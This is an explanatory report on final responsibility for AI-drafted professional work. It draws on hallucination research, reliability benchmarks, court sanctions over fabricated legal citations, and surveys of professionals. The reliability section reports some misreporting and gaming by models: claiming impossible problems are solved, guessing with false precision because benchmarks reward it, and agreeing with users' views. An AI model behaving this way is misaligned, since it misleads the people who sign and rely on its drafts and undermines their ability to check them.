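# Final responsibility for AI-assisted work: how much control people keep over machine drafts and how they check them

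## What it means to answer for a draft a machine wrote

Professionals in many fields now sign text, code and reports that an AI system drafted. A machine draft is work that an AI system generates for a person to review and use. Most machine drafts come from large language models, programs that learn from a vast body of text to produce similar text. Final responsibility belongs to the person who must answer for the finished work, whoever or whatever drafted it. Machine drafts are fluent, usually right and very quick to produce, but checking them still takes a person's time.

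Suppose a building surveyor has spent the morning inspecting a house that a client wants to buy. The surveyor loads notes, damp readings and sixty photographs into a drafting tool, which produces a fourteen-page report in a few minutes. The report is well written. It includes a description of the roof, a count of the slipped tiles in one photograph, and a statement that a previous owner had the roof re-covered in 2014 with the local authority's approval. The client has to decide by five o'clock, so the surveyor has about ten minutes to read the report before signing it.

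### Making, controlling, owning, answering

In the surveyor's office, there are different answers to who made a report, who controlled it, whose it feels like and who answers for it. There is little reason to ask these questions when a person writes a report alone and signs it.

The tool wrote the draft, but control over it is divided. Control here means the power to decide what goes into a draft and how it is produced. The surveyor chose the notes and photographs and can delete any sentence. But months ago, somebody else at the firm set up the template to include a paragraph on the history of the roof in every report. The surveyor's notes contained nothing on that history, and the tool wrote the paragraph anyway. The surveyor can still remove it, but only by noticing within ten minutes that it needs removing.

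Surveyors may differ in their sense of ownership, the feeling that a text is one's own. One may feel that the report is their work because they climbed the ladder and took the readings, even though the tool chose nearly every word. Another might feel that they only approved it.

None of this changes who is responsible. If the roof leaks in the first winter, the buyer will go to the surveyor and the firm. They can explain the error by saying that the tool wrote that sentence, but they are still responsible for it. Liability is the legal form of that responsibility, a duty to pay or exposure to a penalty when the work does harm. Final responsibility is wider, since professionals can have a lot to explain to a client even if they owe nobody money.

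Some experimental evidence suggests that people's sense of owning a text can differ from the authorship they declare. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people produced postcards with GPT-3, an early language model. Participants did not consider themselves the owners or authors of the generated text, yet they often did not credit the AI in public. This was true whether or not the output was tailored to a person's own style. The more influence participants had over the text, the more they felt it was theirs.

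Postcards carry no professional duty and GPT-3 is long obsolete, so the result should not be applied directly to surveyors. But it suggests a reason to distrust the feeling of ownership as a guide. If people feel more ownership of a text the more they influence it, a surveyor who rewrites the opening page may come to feel familiar with the whole report, including a sentence about 2014 that nobody has checked.

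### An old practice with a new kind of drafter

People have long signed work that others wrote. Politicians deliver speeches by ghostwriters, and senior lawyers sign letters that juniors drafted. For years, translators have also done post-editing, which means correcting a machine translation and delivering the result as their own work. Draxler and colleagues attribute ghostwriting to ordinary motives, such as lack of time or writing skill, and to less creditable ones, including financial interest in medical publishing.

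According to Draxler and colleagues' summary of its criteria, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors expects an author to have contributed significantly to the work, drafted or critically revised it, approved the published version and taken responsibility for all aspects of it. A language model can draft text but cannot take responsibility for it, and the journal *Nature* is among the publishers whose policies discourage or prohibit naming one as an author.

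AI tools can produce drafts faster than people can review them. Before these tools, a junior surveyor might need a day or two to write a report that a senior colleague could read properly in an hour, so review kept up with drafting. When a tool produces fourteen pages in minutes, review becomes the slowest step, and there is constant temptation to rush it.

The other change is in how the senior colleague can resolve a doubt. They can ask a junior where the 2014 date came from. The junior may remember ringing the council, or admit that they never did, and has a reputation to lose if they lie. The surveyor can type the same question into the tool, but nobody can discipline or sue the tool, and its reply is more generated text. Unless the reply leads to a document the surveyor can open, it needs as much checking as the original sentence.

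### Proofreading and verification

The surveyor could spend the ten minutes on proofreading or on verification. Proofreading means reading a draft for faults visible on the page, such as errors in wording or grammar and inconsistencies. It would catch a misspelled street name, or a chimney that is on the north side on page 3 and the south side on page 9. Verification means comparing the draft's claims with something outside it. The surveyor would check the damp readings against the notebook, recount the tiles in the photograph and look up the roof approval in the council's records.

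Proofreading takes longer as a document gets longer, but the time needed for verification depends on how many claims the document contains and how hard each source is to reach. Verifying a single sentence about a 2014 approval may take longer than verifying three pages on the condition of the windows. Rereading can't replace verification, because it won't catch a wrong date that appears consistently throughout the report.

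The two checks overlapped somewhat when people wrote the drafts. A junior who had not done the research often wrote vaguely or clumsily, and a practised reader learned to slow down at those places. Machine drafts give far fewer such clues. A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is a plausible item that the system invented, such as the non-existent court cases that judges have sanctioned lawyers for citing. It is written as confidently as the text around it.

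In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots, none of them searching the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Each gave a plausible title in roughly the right field. The chatbots dated the dissertation to 2002, 2005 and 2007 and placed it at Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and MIT. None got the title or the year right, but a reader who saw only one of the answers would find nothing in it that looked wrong.

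Their explanation starts from a simpler task than writing. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and a sorter who must label each one. Any language model can serve as the sorter, because one can take the probability it assigns to a statement and call the statement valid when that probability is above a threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of error when it generates text is tied to its rate of error as a sorter:

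generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − (number of valid statements ÷ number of erroneous ones) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's total probability for the statements above the threshold departs from their true share in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining, the stage when a model learns from its body of text. The ratio before it is also small wherever there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

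A model's error rate therefore depends on how hard it is to sort correct statements from incorrect ones. Misspellings are easy to sort out because spelling follows patterns that recur millions of times, and models rarely produce them. Birthdays follow no pattern, so when a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, sorting can do little better than chance and is wrong about half the time. Doubling that gives an error rate close to one for the birthdays the model writes. A related bound applies to facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur a single time, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The date of a roof approval on a particular street is much more like a birthday than like spelling. Proofreading therefore finds largely the faults that models have learned to avoid, while errors should be concentrated in arbitrary particulars,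 which need verification.

These bounds describe a model straight after pretraining. Developers then train it further, and could in principle teach it to reply "I don't know" wherever the sorting is hard. This has only partly happened, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how tests are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a one in ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Models tuned to do well on such tests learn to guess, and to give precise answers such as "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would be more honest. A busy reader tends to take that precision as a sign that somebody looked the answer up.

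*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews a further cause, which is that human raters, whose preferences shape the later training, favour responses that agree with them. A surveyor whose notes suggest that a roof is sound might then get a draft that suggests the same. The review also cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so they do have some internal signal of doubt. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), however, describes models assigning high probability to wrong answers, most severely on rare topics. Both findings can hold, since answering a multiple-choice question is very different from stating an obscure fact in free prose. Either way, the professional who signs the draft usually can't see how probable the model rated each statement.

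*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) documents cases in which models detect that a problem has no solution but still report it as solved. A reviewer would have to work through the problem again to catch this.

### How reliable the drafts are in late 2026

Models have improved a great deal since those dissertation titles, so a reader might wonder whether all this still matters. The most direct recent test of everyday dependability is Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which put 544 easy questions to 18 models. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam, a task similar to counting slipped tiles. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, to show whether a model that handles one version also handles the others.

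The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and 100% when they had several tries and any success counted. A stricter measure requires a model to answer all four variants of a question correctly on repeated attempts. On that measure, the five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Weaker models did far worse. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at its best and what it did every time ranged from under 8 percentage points to 80.

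These error rates do not describe office work, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it, which tilts the exam towards known weak spots. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, breaks that figure down further, attributing 31% of wrong answers to misjudged position, direction or path and 23% to miscounted objects. Professionals therefore have more reason to worry about drafts based on photographs, plans or scanned tables than about those based on clean text.

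Even when 97% of answers are right, many whole reports can contain an error. If the survey report makes twenty checkable claims, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, about 46% of such reports would contain at least one error. Real errors probably cluster, which would leave more reports clean and some with several faults, but a 97% score per answer still does not mean that 97% of reports are free of errors. One good run also does not guarantee another. In the engineering tests of *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems in one set on every run. The smaller GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them on all three runs, although the margins of error on the two models' first-run scores had overlapped.

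Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra has a "hallucination rate" of 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol one of 55%. This rate measures how readily a model guesses when it lacks the answer to a factual question, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Astra came second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for factual accuracy, but it still tends to answer when its knowledge runs out. Artificial Analysis also found that Sol was more likely than its predecessor to omit key facts on one question-answering test. Omissions are even harder to spot in a draft than wrong guesses.

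A draft can have every fact right and still not be work that a professional should sign. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes after early use of Fable 5.2 that its unevenness is no longer a matter of simple errors or hallucinations, which makes the remaining gaps harder to describe. This is one experienced user's judgement of one model, and it is hard to reconcile with Artificial Analysis' figures for a close competitor, but it is consistent with tests at the research group Epoch AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the group gave models its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning, and marked them as it would an employee. The leading models scored 65% on average. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six models, including the newest two, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met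 the employee standard.

### Stakes and automation bias

How much this matters depends on how much harm an error would do, to whom, and how hard it would be to undo. A misspelled street name briefly embarrasses the surveyor, who sends a corrected copy. The mistake in the 2014 sentence takes up about as much space on the page, but it could leave the buyer paying for a new roof, and a corrected copy won't help once the sale has gone through.

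Human oversight, the arrangements that let a person notice, question, correct or stop what an AI system produces, depends on the reader's willingness to disagree with the draft. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, works against that willingness. Experimenters look for it by planting errors in machine drafts and counting the ones that reviewers miss. In the surveyor's case, the overlooked evidence might be a line in that morning's notebook, "felt torn at ridge, looks original", which contradicts the report's claim that the whole roof dates to 2014.

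## Who answers under professional rules, and what happens when nobody checked

Most professional rules would make the surveyor answer for the 2014 sentence, even though they don't mention AI, because they hold the person who signs or delivers the work responsible for it. Newer rules add instructions about checking but vary in how much they call for.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

American lawyers have left the fullest record, because judges read their filings and publish reasons when they punish someone. The main federal rule, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, long predates language models. A lawyer who presents a paper to a federal court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it.

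Judge Julie Robinson applied the rule to a machine draft in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a patent case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. An invented case is not existing law, so citing one is a breach. The test is whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the document, so an honest mistake can still break the rule. A lawyer cannot pass the duty to a colleague, however experienced. The breach was filing ChatGPT's output without confirming that the cases existed and supported the argument; Robinson did not object to the use of ChatGPT itself. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a court in North Carolina likewise held a former government lawyer responsible for the fabricated quotations in his brief, regardless of how they got there.

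Federal courts disagree about whether a judge who raises the problem without a request from the other side must find bad faith before imposing a Rule 11 sanction. The appeals court that covers New York requires that finding if the lawyer has had no chance to withdraw the paper, but the one that covers Kansas does not. A careless brief can therefore lead to a Rule 11 sanction in Kansas when the same brief might not in New York, although judges also have other powers to punish abuse of the court.

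Formal Opinion 512 of the American Bar Association, issued in July 2024, covers the duties of managing and supervising lawyers as well as those of the lawyer who signs the work. It advises on the association's model rules of conduct, which bind lawyers only in the versions their states adopt. Managing lawyers must set clear policies on generative AI, and supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to see that their juniors are trained and comply. Under the opinion, the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task.

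In late May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require that filings include a verification that the authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited", according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Careful lawyers already checked this, but the rule is less flexible than a requirement of reasonable inquiry, because a statement that a case exists is either true or false. It is less clear whether a real case cited for something it doesn't hold counts as "accurately cited". The Kansas brief had several of those errors, which take longer to catch because somebody has to read the case as well as look it up.

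Some judges have issued their own instructions. *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings*, Robertson's January 2026 guidelines for one federal judge's courtroom, applies the same certification to people who represent themselves. These people have no law licence to lose and often no access to a legal database.

### Doctors, scientific authors and the EU's AI Act

The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline American doctors, adopted a statement on AI in April 2024. Under the statement, doctors who choose to use AI are responsible for how they respond to its recommendations and should be able to give reasons for following or rejecting them. A doctor who approved a machine-drafted note because it read well would have no medical reason to give. The statement guides the boards but is not law.

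The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose authorship criteria exclude language models, asks authors to disclose AI assistance when they submit an article. It also tells them to review AI output carefully, because it can sound authoritative while being wrong, incomplete or biased. The committee holds authors accountable for the whole work and expects each of them to know which colleague is responsible for which part. A research team can therefore divide the checking if it keeps track of who did what. Lawyers who sign the same brief can also divide the work, but under Rule 11 each of them is still responsible for the whole brief.

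Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, is mainly about design. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help judges research the law, must build them so that a person can oversee them in use. That person should be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

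These articles come closer than Rule 11 to listing what a reviewer needs. But an ordinary drafting tool in a surveyor's or lawyer's office will usually fall outside the high-risk category, so the articles do little to help the person using it. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would also delay the high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring.

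Under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. It can omit the label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act does not define how thorough the review must be, so ten minutes of proofreading might be enough. Under an early draft of the Commission's voluntary code of practice, from December 2025, publishers that rely on the exemption would keep records of the review and of who held responsibility. Such records would make it harder to invent a review afterwards, though they wouldn't ensure that the review was good.

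### A firm with training, a policy and a second review

Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, had the policy and training that Opinion 512 recommends. Its lawyers could use generative AI only after completing two training modules, and the firm tracked completion. The firm trained them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual required them to check every answer and citation independently. The firm also had a general process for reviewing citations, regardless of who had drafted them.

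On April 9, 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the Manhattan bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. The motion contained fabrications, and lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, a firm on the other side, found the false citations. Nine days after the filing, Sullivan & Cromwell partner Andrew Dietderich explained the failure to the judge in a letter, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026). He wrote that the people preparing the motion had not followed the firm's AI policy and that the citation review had then missed the false citations.

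Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) reports roughly 40 corrections to the motion and the papers filed with it. The motion cited one decision as being in volume 503 of the bankruptcy reports, from 2014, but it is in volume 543, from 2016. The motion also quoted a sentence from that decision, which the firm replaced with a paraphrase. A reviewer would have had to open the case to catch either error, because proofreading the motion would not have revealed them.

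Dietderich wrote that, besides the AI errors, the review had missed mistakes that seemed wholly or partly manual, and the firm found clerical errors in other filings that it did not attribute to AI. The citation review was therefore probably unreliable before the firm used it on AI drafts. A weak review may have done little damage when junior lawyers wrote the briefs, because few briefs contained invented cases.

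Joe Patrice, who wrote the Above the Law article, argues that nothing replaces having a junior lawyer print out the cases and check them line by line, and then a more senior lawyer do it again. He also suspects, plausibly, that people edit more lightly once AI has done the early steps. But Dietderich did not explain whether someone did the line-by-line check and missed the errors or nobody did it. A firm would fix the first problem by changing how people check, and the second by refusing to file anything until someone has checked it.

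The firm handled the aftermath well. Dietderich learned of the errors on a Thursday evening and rang Boies Schiller on Friday to thank them and apologise. On Saturday he sent the judge a list of every error, with a corrected motion to follow that day. He took responsibility himself and did not name a junior. The clients, liquidators trying to trace billions of dollars for fraud victims, still lost a couple of weeks by Patrice's estimate.

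The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, did the opposite. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of such decisions, records that they cited at least six non-existent cases and at first stood by them. They also gave the court copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had written too. The judge found bad faith and fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total, largely because of how they behaved after the citations were challenged.

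Opposing counsel do not reliably catch AI errors. Earlier in 2026, Boies Schiller itself failed to catch AI errors by a partner firm in a case against Amazon, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. In *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi ordered all four lawyers, on both sides, to explain filings that contained hallucinated citations.

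### Several signatures on one document

The Kansas case shows how the duty applies when several people sign. Five lawyers signed two briefs in July 2025. One had used ChatGPT to find supporting cases, and at one point had asked it to act as the judge and write an order in his client's favour. He didn't tell the other four. The briefs misquoted real cases, cited others for things they didn't hold, and relied on one that did not exist. The opposing side listed the errors in its reply.

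| Signer | Part in the briefs | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter, from another firm | Used ChatGPT and checked none of its citations | $5,000, removal from the case, an order to report himself to state disciplinary bodies and to file new checking procedures |
| Lead lawyer, who ran his firm | Did not read the briefs | $3,000 and an order to set up checking procedures |
| Senior lawyer at the same firm | Did not read the briefs, and was abroad on holiday when they went in | $3,000 |
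| Local counsel, who filed the briefs | Read them on the day they were due but checked no citations | $1,000 |
| Junior lawyer at the lead lawyer's firm | Drafted other sections and made small edits, with no instruction to check the substance | Public admonishment only, which the other four also received |

Robinson found all five in breach. Each of them owed the whole duty, and she considered their different roles only when she set the penalties.

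Each lawyer had a reason to think someone else had checked. The local counsel relied on the drafters for the citations. The lead lawyer and his senior colleague pointed to their firm's ban on AI, which did not bind the outside lawyer who wrote the draft. Robinson told the lead lawyer that a ban was not enough without training, enforcement or verification. Sullivan & Cromwell's experience suggests that training and a written duty to verify are also insufficient.

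In another case, a lawyer with nearly 40 years' experience made the opposite excuse from the Kansas local counsel, saying that he did not normally practise law and left court filings to local counsel. The judge was not persuaded, according to an order quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

In a similar Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found in November 2026 that three lawyers had broken rules of professional conduct over AI-generated authorities in a 2025 brief. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge issued $3,000 sanctions against only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

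The local counsel in Kansas, who had also received the briefs on the last day, accepted that he should have checked them. He had suspended himself from acting as local counsel for a year, and he paid $1,000. Late delivery excused neither man, but judges evidently agree more about who is in breach than about what the penalty should be. Kearney (2026), in *Lifetime Well LLC v. ibspot.com Inc*, held local counsel in Pennsylvania and the supervising lawyer to the same duty over a draft that a junior had not checked. Local lawyers there swear to ensure that their out-of-town colleagues follow the court's rules.

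Lawyers who own up to their errors seem to receive lighter sanctions. In August, Choe-Groves (2026), a federal judge in Delaware, declined to sanction a lawyer, citing the lawyer's understanding of how serious the error was. In Kansas, Robinson noted that the two lawyers she fined $3,000 showed no remorse, while the local counsel did. But those two lawyers also hadn't opened the briefs, so the difference in fines can't show how much remorse mattered.

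### How many cases, and whose

Damien Charlotin, who teaches law in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on content invented by AI, plus a few in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put his worldwide total at 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of those decisions written that year. By May 17, 2026, the total had grown by a little over five a day, to 1,455, and by October it had reportedly reached 2,184. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counted 100 suspected or confirmed cases in Britain by October 28.

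These totals include cases involving people without a lawyer, who accounted for about 60% of the 1,058 American cases that the UNC Law Library drew from the database at the start of June 2026. That leaves roughly 420 in which a lawyer was at fault. But the database includes only errors that somebody caught and a court wrote about. Without knowing how many filings involved AI, nobody can use the totals to calculate an error rate, or tell whether lawyers are getting more careless or simply using AI more.

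In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford's Pfefferkorn looked up the firms involved in 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, decided between June 2023 and early October 2025. She left out people representing themselves. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, 50% were lawyers practising alone and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two incidents involved firms with more than 1,000 lawyers.

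Small firms account for 90% of the errors, but whether they are more error-prone than large firms depends on how much of the work they do. If they filed 90% of all briefs, their error rate would match that of large firms, and if they filed half, it would be nine times as high. Pfefferkorn doesn't give their share of all briefs, though she does describe the profession as dominated by small and solo practices. Her explanation is that overworked lawyers with little support are more tempted by AI and have less time to check it. This is reasonable, but the 90% figure can't confirm it.

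The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the cases. Of these, 18 involved ChatGPT, six involved Westlaw's AI tools and three involved those of LexisNexis. Westlaw and LexisNexis are the two main legal research services, so even the output of paid specialist products needed checking.

Penalties have grown along with the totals. In April 2025 a New York judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. By the end of that year an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay a combined $59,500. The largest sums arise because opposing lawyers now claim for the time they spent exposing the errors, according to Bloomberg Law. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October 2026 a New York judge, who had already imposed sanctions that ended the case, ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. A month earlier,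 a federal judge had barred a California lawyer from representing his clients in a Massachusetts dispute, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

### A refund from Deloitte

Most professional work has no judge to read it and no opponent with a motive to look for mistakes. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report worth about A$440,000 to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. It assessed the government's system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed a made-up quotation from a court judgment and references to works that did not exist.

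Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed in the new version that it had used a GPT-4o system, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the substance and recommendations had not changed. Even if that is true, a client pays for references partly so that readers can test the recommendations, which they can't do with false references.

The firm's duty here came from its contract, so it refunded money. Unlike the Kansas order, the public record does not single out an individual. Detection depended on the luck of having a reader who knew the field well enough to find a cited book suspicious. Without him, the department might have relied on the references for years.

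### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) raises a serious objection to the rule that the signer answers for the work. She compares people who work with automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which buckles in a crash to protect the driver. When a system fails, blame falls on the nearest human, who may have had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised for. Much of the public account attributed the crash to pilot error.

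In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies require. He also thinks these policies do harm, because a nominal human check makes a faulty system look safe and lets the agency and the vendor avoid blame. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify that use and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

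Elish's description fits the surveyor, who had someone else's template and ten minutes for the check, fairly well. It also fits the junior lawyer in Kansas, whose seniors did not expect him to examine the arguments and who was in a poor position to challenge a co-counsel with 30 years' experience. Robinson acknowledged this, did not fine him and ordered the head of his firm to fix the procedures. But she still found him in breach and named him in a public order.

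Elish's objection is about people who lack control, and it fits most of the other sanctioned lawyers badly because they had control and didn't use it. The drafter in Kansas chose the tool, wrote the prompts and could have asked for more time. The two who did not read the briefs could have opened them and, as Robinson pointed out, did not have to sign.

Defenders of the rule can also reply that only the signer can do the job. Penalties don't affect a language model, but they give the signer a reason to check, and the signer is the last person who can stop a bad document from going out. If signers could blame the tool, they would have less reason to open the sources, and the client or the court would bear the consequences.

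This reply seems right, but it shows only that some human or organisation must answer, not that the signer should answer alone. There is also no good evidence on how well the threat of penalties works. Recorded cases have multiplied while fines have risen, which suggests weak deterrence, but the use of AI has spread over the same period and the number of careful filings is unknown. Pfefferkorn expects that some lawyers would file fabrications even after certifying that they understood the risk. Penalties also don't give reviewers more time to check.

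The fairest version of the rule would therefore consider what the signer was able to do. People who had the sources, enough time and the power to refuse should be held fully responsible. Where a manager withheld one of these, much of the penalty should fall on the manager. Robinson did roughly this when she fined the head of the firm and spared his junior. Liability may also spread to the companies that make the tools. Cai reports in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* that courts in China, Germany and the US are increasingly holding AI providers responsible for managing the risk of hallucination. That could give vendors a reason to make drafts easier to check, for example by linking each claim to a document. Vendor liability would be of little use to a lawyer facing Rule 11, which covers what the lawyer did before signing.

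## How professionals see their own responsibility

A rule can make the surveyor responsible for the 2014 sentence, but the surveyor still has to decide, with ten minutes left, whether to look up the roof approval. A surveyor who feels responsible for the sentence is presumably more likely to check. When researchers ask professionals about final responsibility, they tend to accept it readily. There is less evidence on whether they still feel responsible when a machine has written the draft, and that evidence is less reassuring.

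### Product managers at Microsoft

*Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (Ulloa, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account. It studied product managers at Microsoft from April to June 2025. Product managers decide what software should do and coordinate the people who build it, so they write a lot of specifications, plans and status updates. The researchers emailed a survey to 5,111 of them in one division, and 885 replied. Of those respondents, 731 let the researchers examine records of their AI use, and 15 were interviewed for about half an hour each.

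Among respondents who did not manage other people, 62% said they used AI daily or almost daily, and 73% used it to draft or refine documents. How often people said they used AI correlated only moderately (0.37) with the number of queries in their usage records. This may partly be because the records covered one Microsoft tool, while the question covered all AI tools. Still, if people report how often they use AI this imprecisely, their accounts of how carefully they check its output should also be treated with some caution.

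Ulloa and colleagues grouped recurring themes from the interviews and written answers into a framework. Before handing a task to AI, product managers weighed identity (whether the task was part of who they were professionally), accountability (who would answer for the result) and personal and social dynamics (how using AI would make them feel or look). Each consideration also applied to the team and the company, as these examples from the study show.

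| | Identity | Accountability | Personal and social dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | A former journalist won't dilute a personal writing voice | A manager can't trust output without a quick way to validate it | One person finds AI-assisted work less satisfying, another finds it less overwhelming |
| Team | Long-serving leaders still expect notes taken by hand | A colleague has to repair AI text that a teammate didn't revise | "Anti-AI" teammates discourage use |
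| Company | Staff see themselves as the first customers for Microsoft's own AI | Privacy, security and customer trust come before speed | Leaders press managers to increase use |

One survey respondent, a product manager, used to write a newsletter and had handed it to AI. The AI was "now responsible but I am still accountable", they wrote, because the newsletter goes out under their name and its mistakes reflect on them. Project managers often call the person who does a task "responsible" and the person who answers for it "accountable", so the product manager had given up the drafting but kept final responsibility. Delegation usually means more than that in the research literature, where Ulloa and colleagues found a definition that also transfers responsibility for the outcome. Another respondent objected to any such transfer, writing that accountability "must not be delegated to non-human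 actors". A third pointed out that a person who makes a terrible mistake can go to jail, whereas an AI doesn't care.

These are clear statements of the duty, but the researchers were looking for themes and did not count how many of the 885 agreed. No one examined what the newsletter's author does before sending it. Two survey questions about problems such as bias and misinformation come closest to comparing attitude with action. While 67% said they were aware of such problems, only 49% said they regularly took steps to reduce them. The teammate repairing unrevised text is another reason to doubt that people always act on the duty they describe. A newsletter carries its author's name to every reader, but when somebody passes a poor draft to a colleague, the colleague does the extra work.

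Microsoft also builds and sells AI, and all seven researchers had Microsoft affiliations. A quarter of the managers surveyed mentioned pressure from leadership to use AI more, and one respondent wrote that staff had no choice. Employees under that pressure have some reason to sound both careful and enthusiastic. Opinions could be quite different at a company that discourages AI.

### What the 47% leaves out

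In Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026*, 47% of professionals placed final responsibility for errors in AI-assisted work on the individual professional. Thomson Reuters surveyed 1,816 people in law, tax, audit, accounting, compliance, risk and global trade in March and April 2026. They worked for private firms, companies and governments in 62 countries, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap Between AI* (2026).

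Thomson Reuters calls this answer unambiguous, but 53% of the sample did not give it. How much that matters depends on what they chose instead. Some may have meant the firm, a supervising partner or several people at once, and professional rules place duties on all of these. It would be much more worrying if many meant the software company. *The AI value gap*, an article on Thomson Reuters' website, contrasts the professional with "the vendor or the model" but gives no percentage for either.

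The company sells AI tools to these professions, and the article uses the 47% figure to promote what it calls Fiduciary-Grade AI, which is supposed to trace each important claim to a source. It argues that professionals' instinct to take responsibility holds up only when their tools can support it. Links to sources make a draft easier to check, but the Kansas lawyers would have owed the court the same duty whatever tool they used. A buyer who reads the article too quickly might think a better product takes over part of that duty.

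The same article reports that 34% of respondents admitted using AI tools their organisation had not approved and could not see. Some of them presumably also hold themselves responsible for errors, but they can't easily ask a colleague to check a machine draft if the firm isn't supposed to know it exists.

The survey question was also general. Someone may sincerely say that professionals are responsible for errors in AI-assisted work and still feel differently about a particular paragraph they did not write.

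### After the machine has written the draft

In an experiment reported in *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) asked people about responsibility just after they had finished writing. They recruited 379 American crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, to write an essay or a story of 200 to 250 words. Everyone could choose to write alone for $3. About half could instead have ChatGPT polish text they had written, and the rest could have it write a first draft for them to revise. The pay for the AI option varied at random between $1.50 and $4.50.

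Afterwards, participants rated how willing they were to take responsibility if critics found fault with their article. Compared with people who had written alone, essay writers who started from a generated draft were less willing to accept responsibility for deceptive content, invasion of privacy and discrimination. Story writers who did so were less willing only for deceptive content. Neither group showed a significant difference for plagiarism. The question about deceptive content gave misinformation as its example, so it would cover fabrications.

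On average, participants would give up about 85 cents of the $3 for a generated draft, but only 10 cents for editing help. Drafts were also the kind of help that was clearly linked to less willingness to answer for the result.

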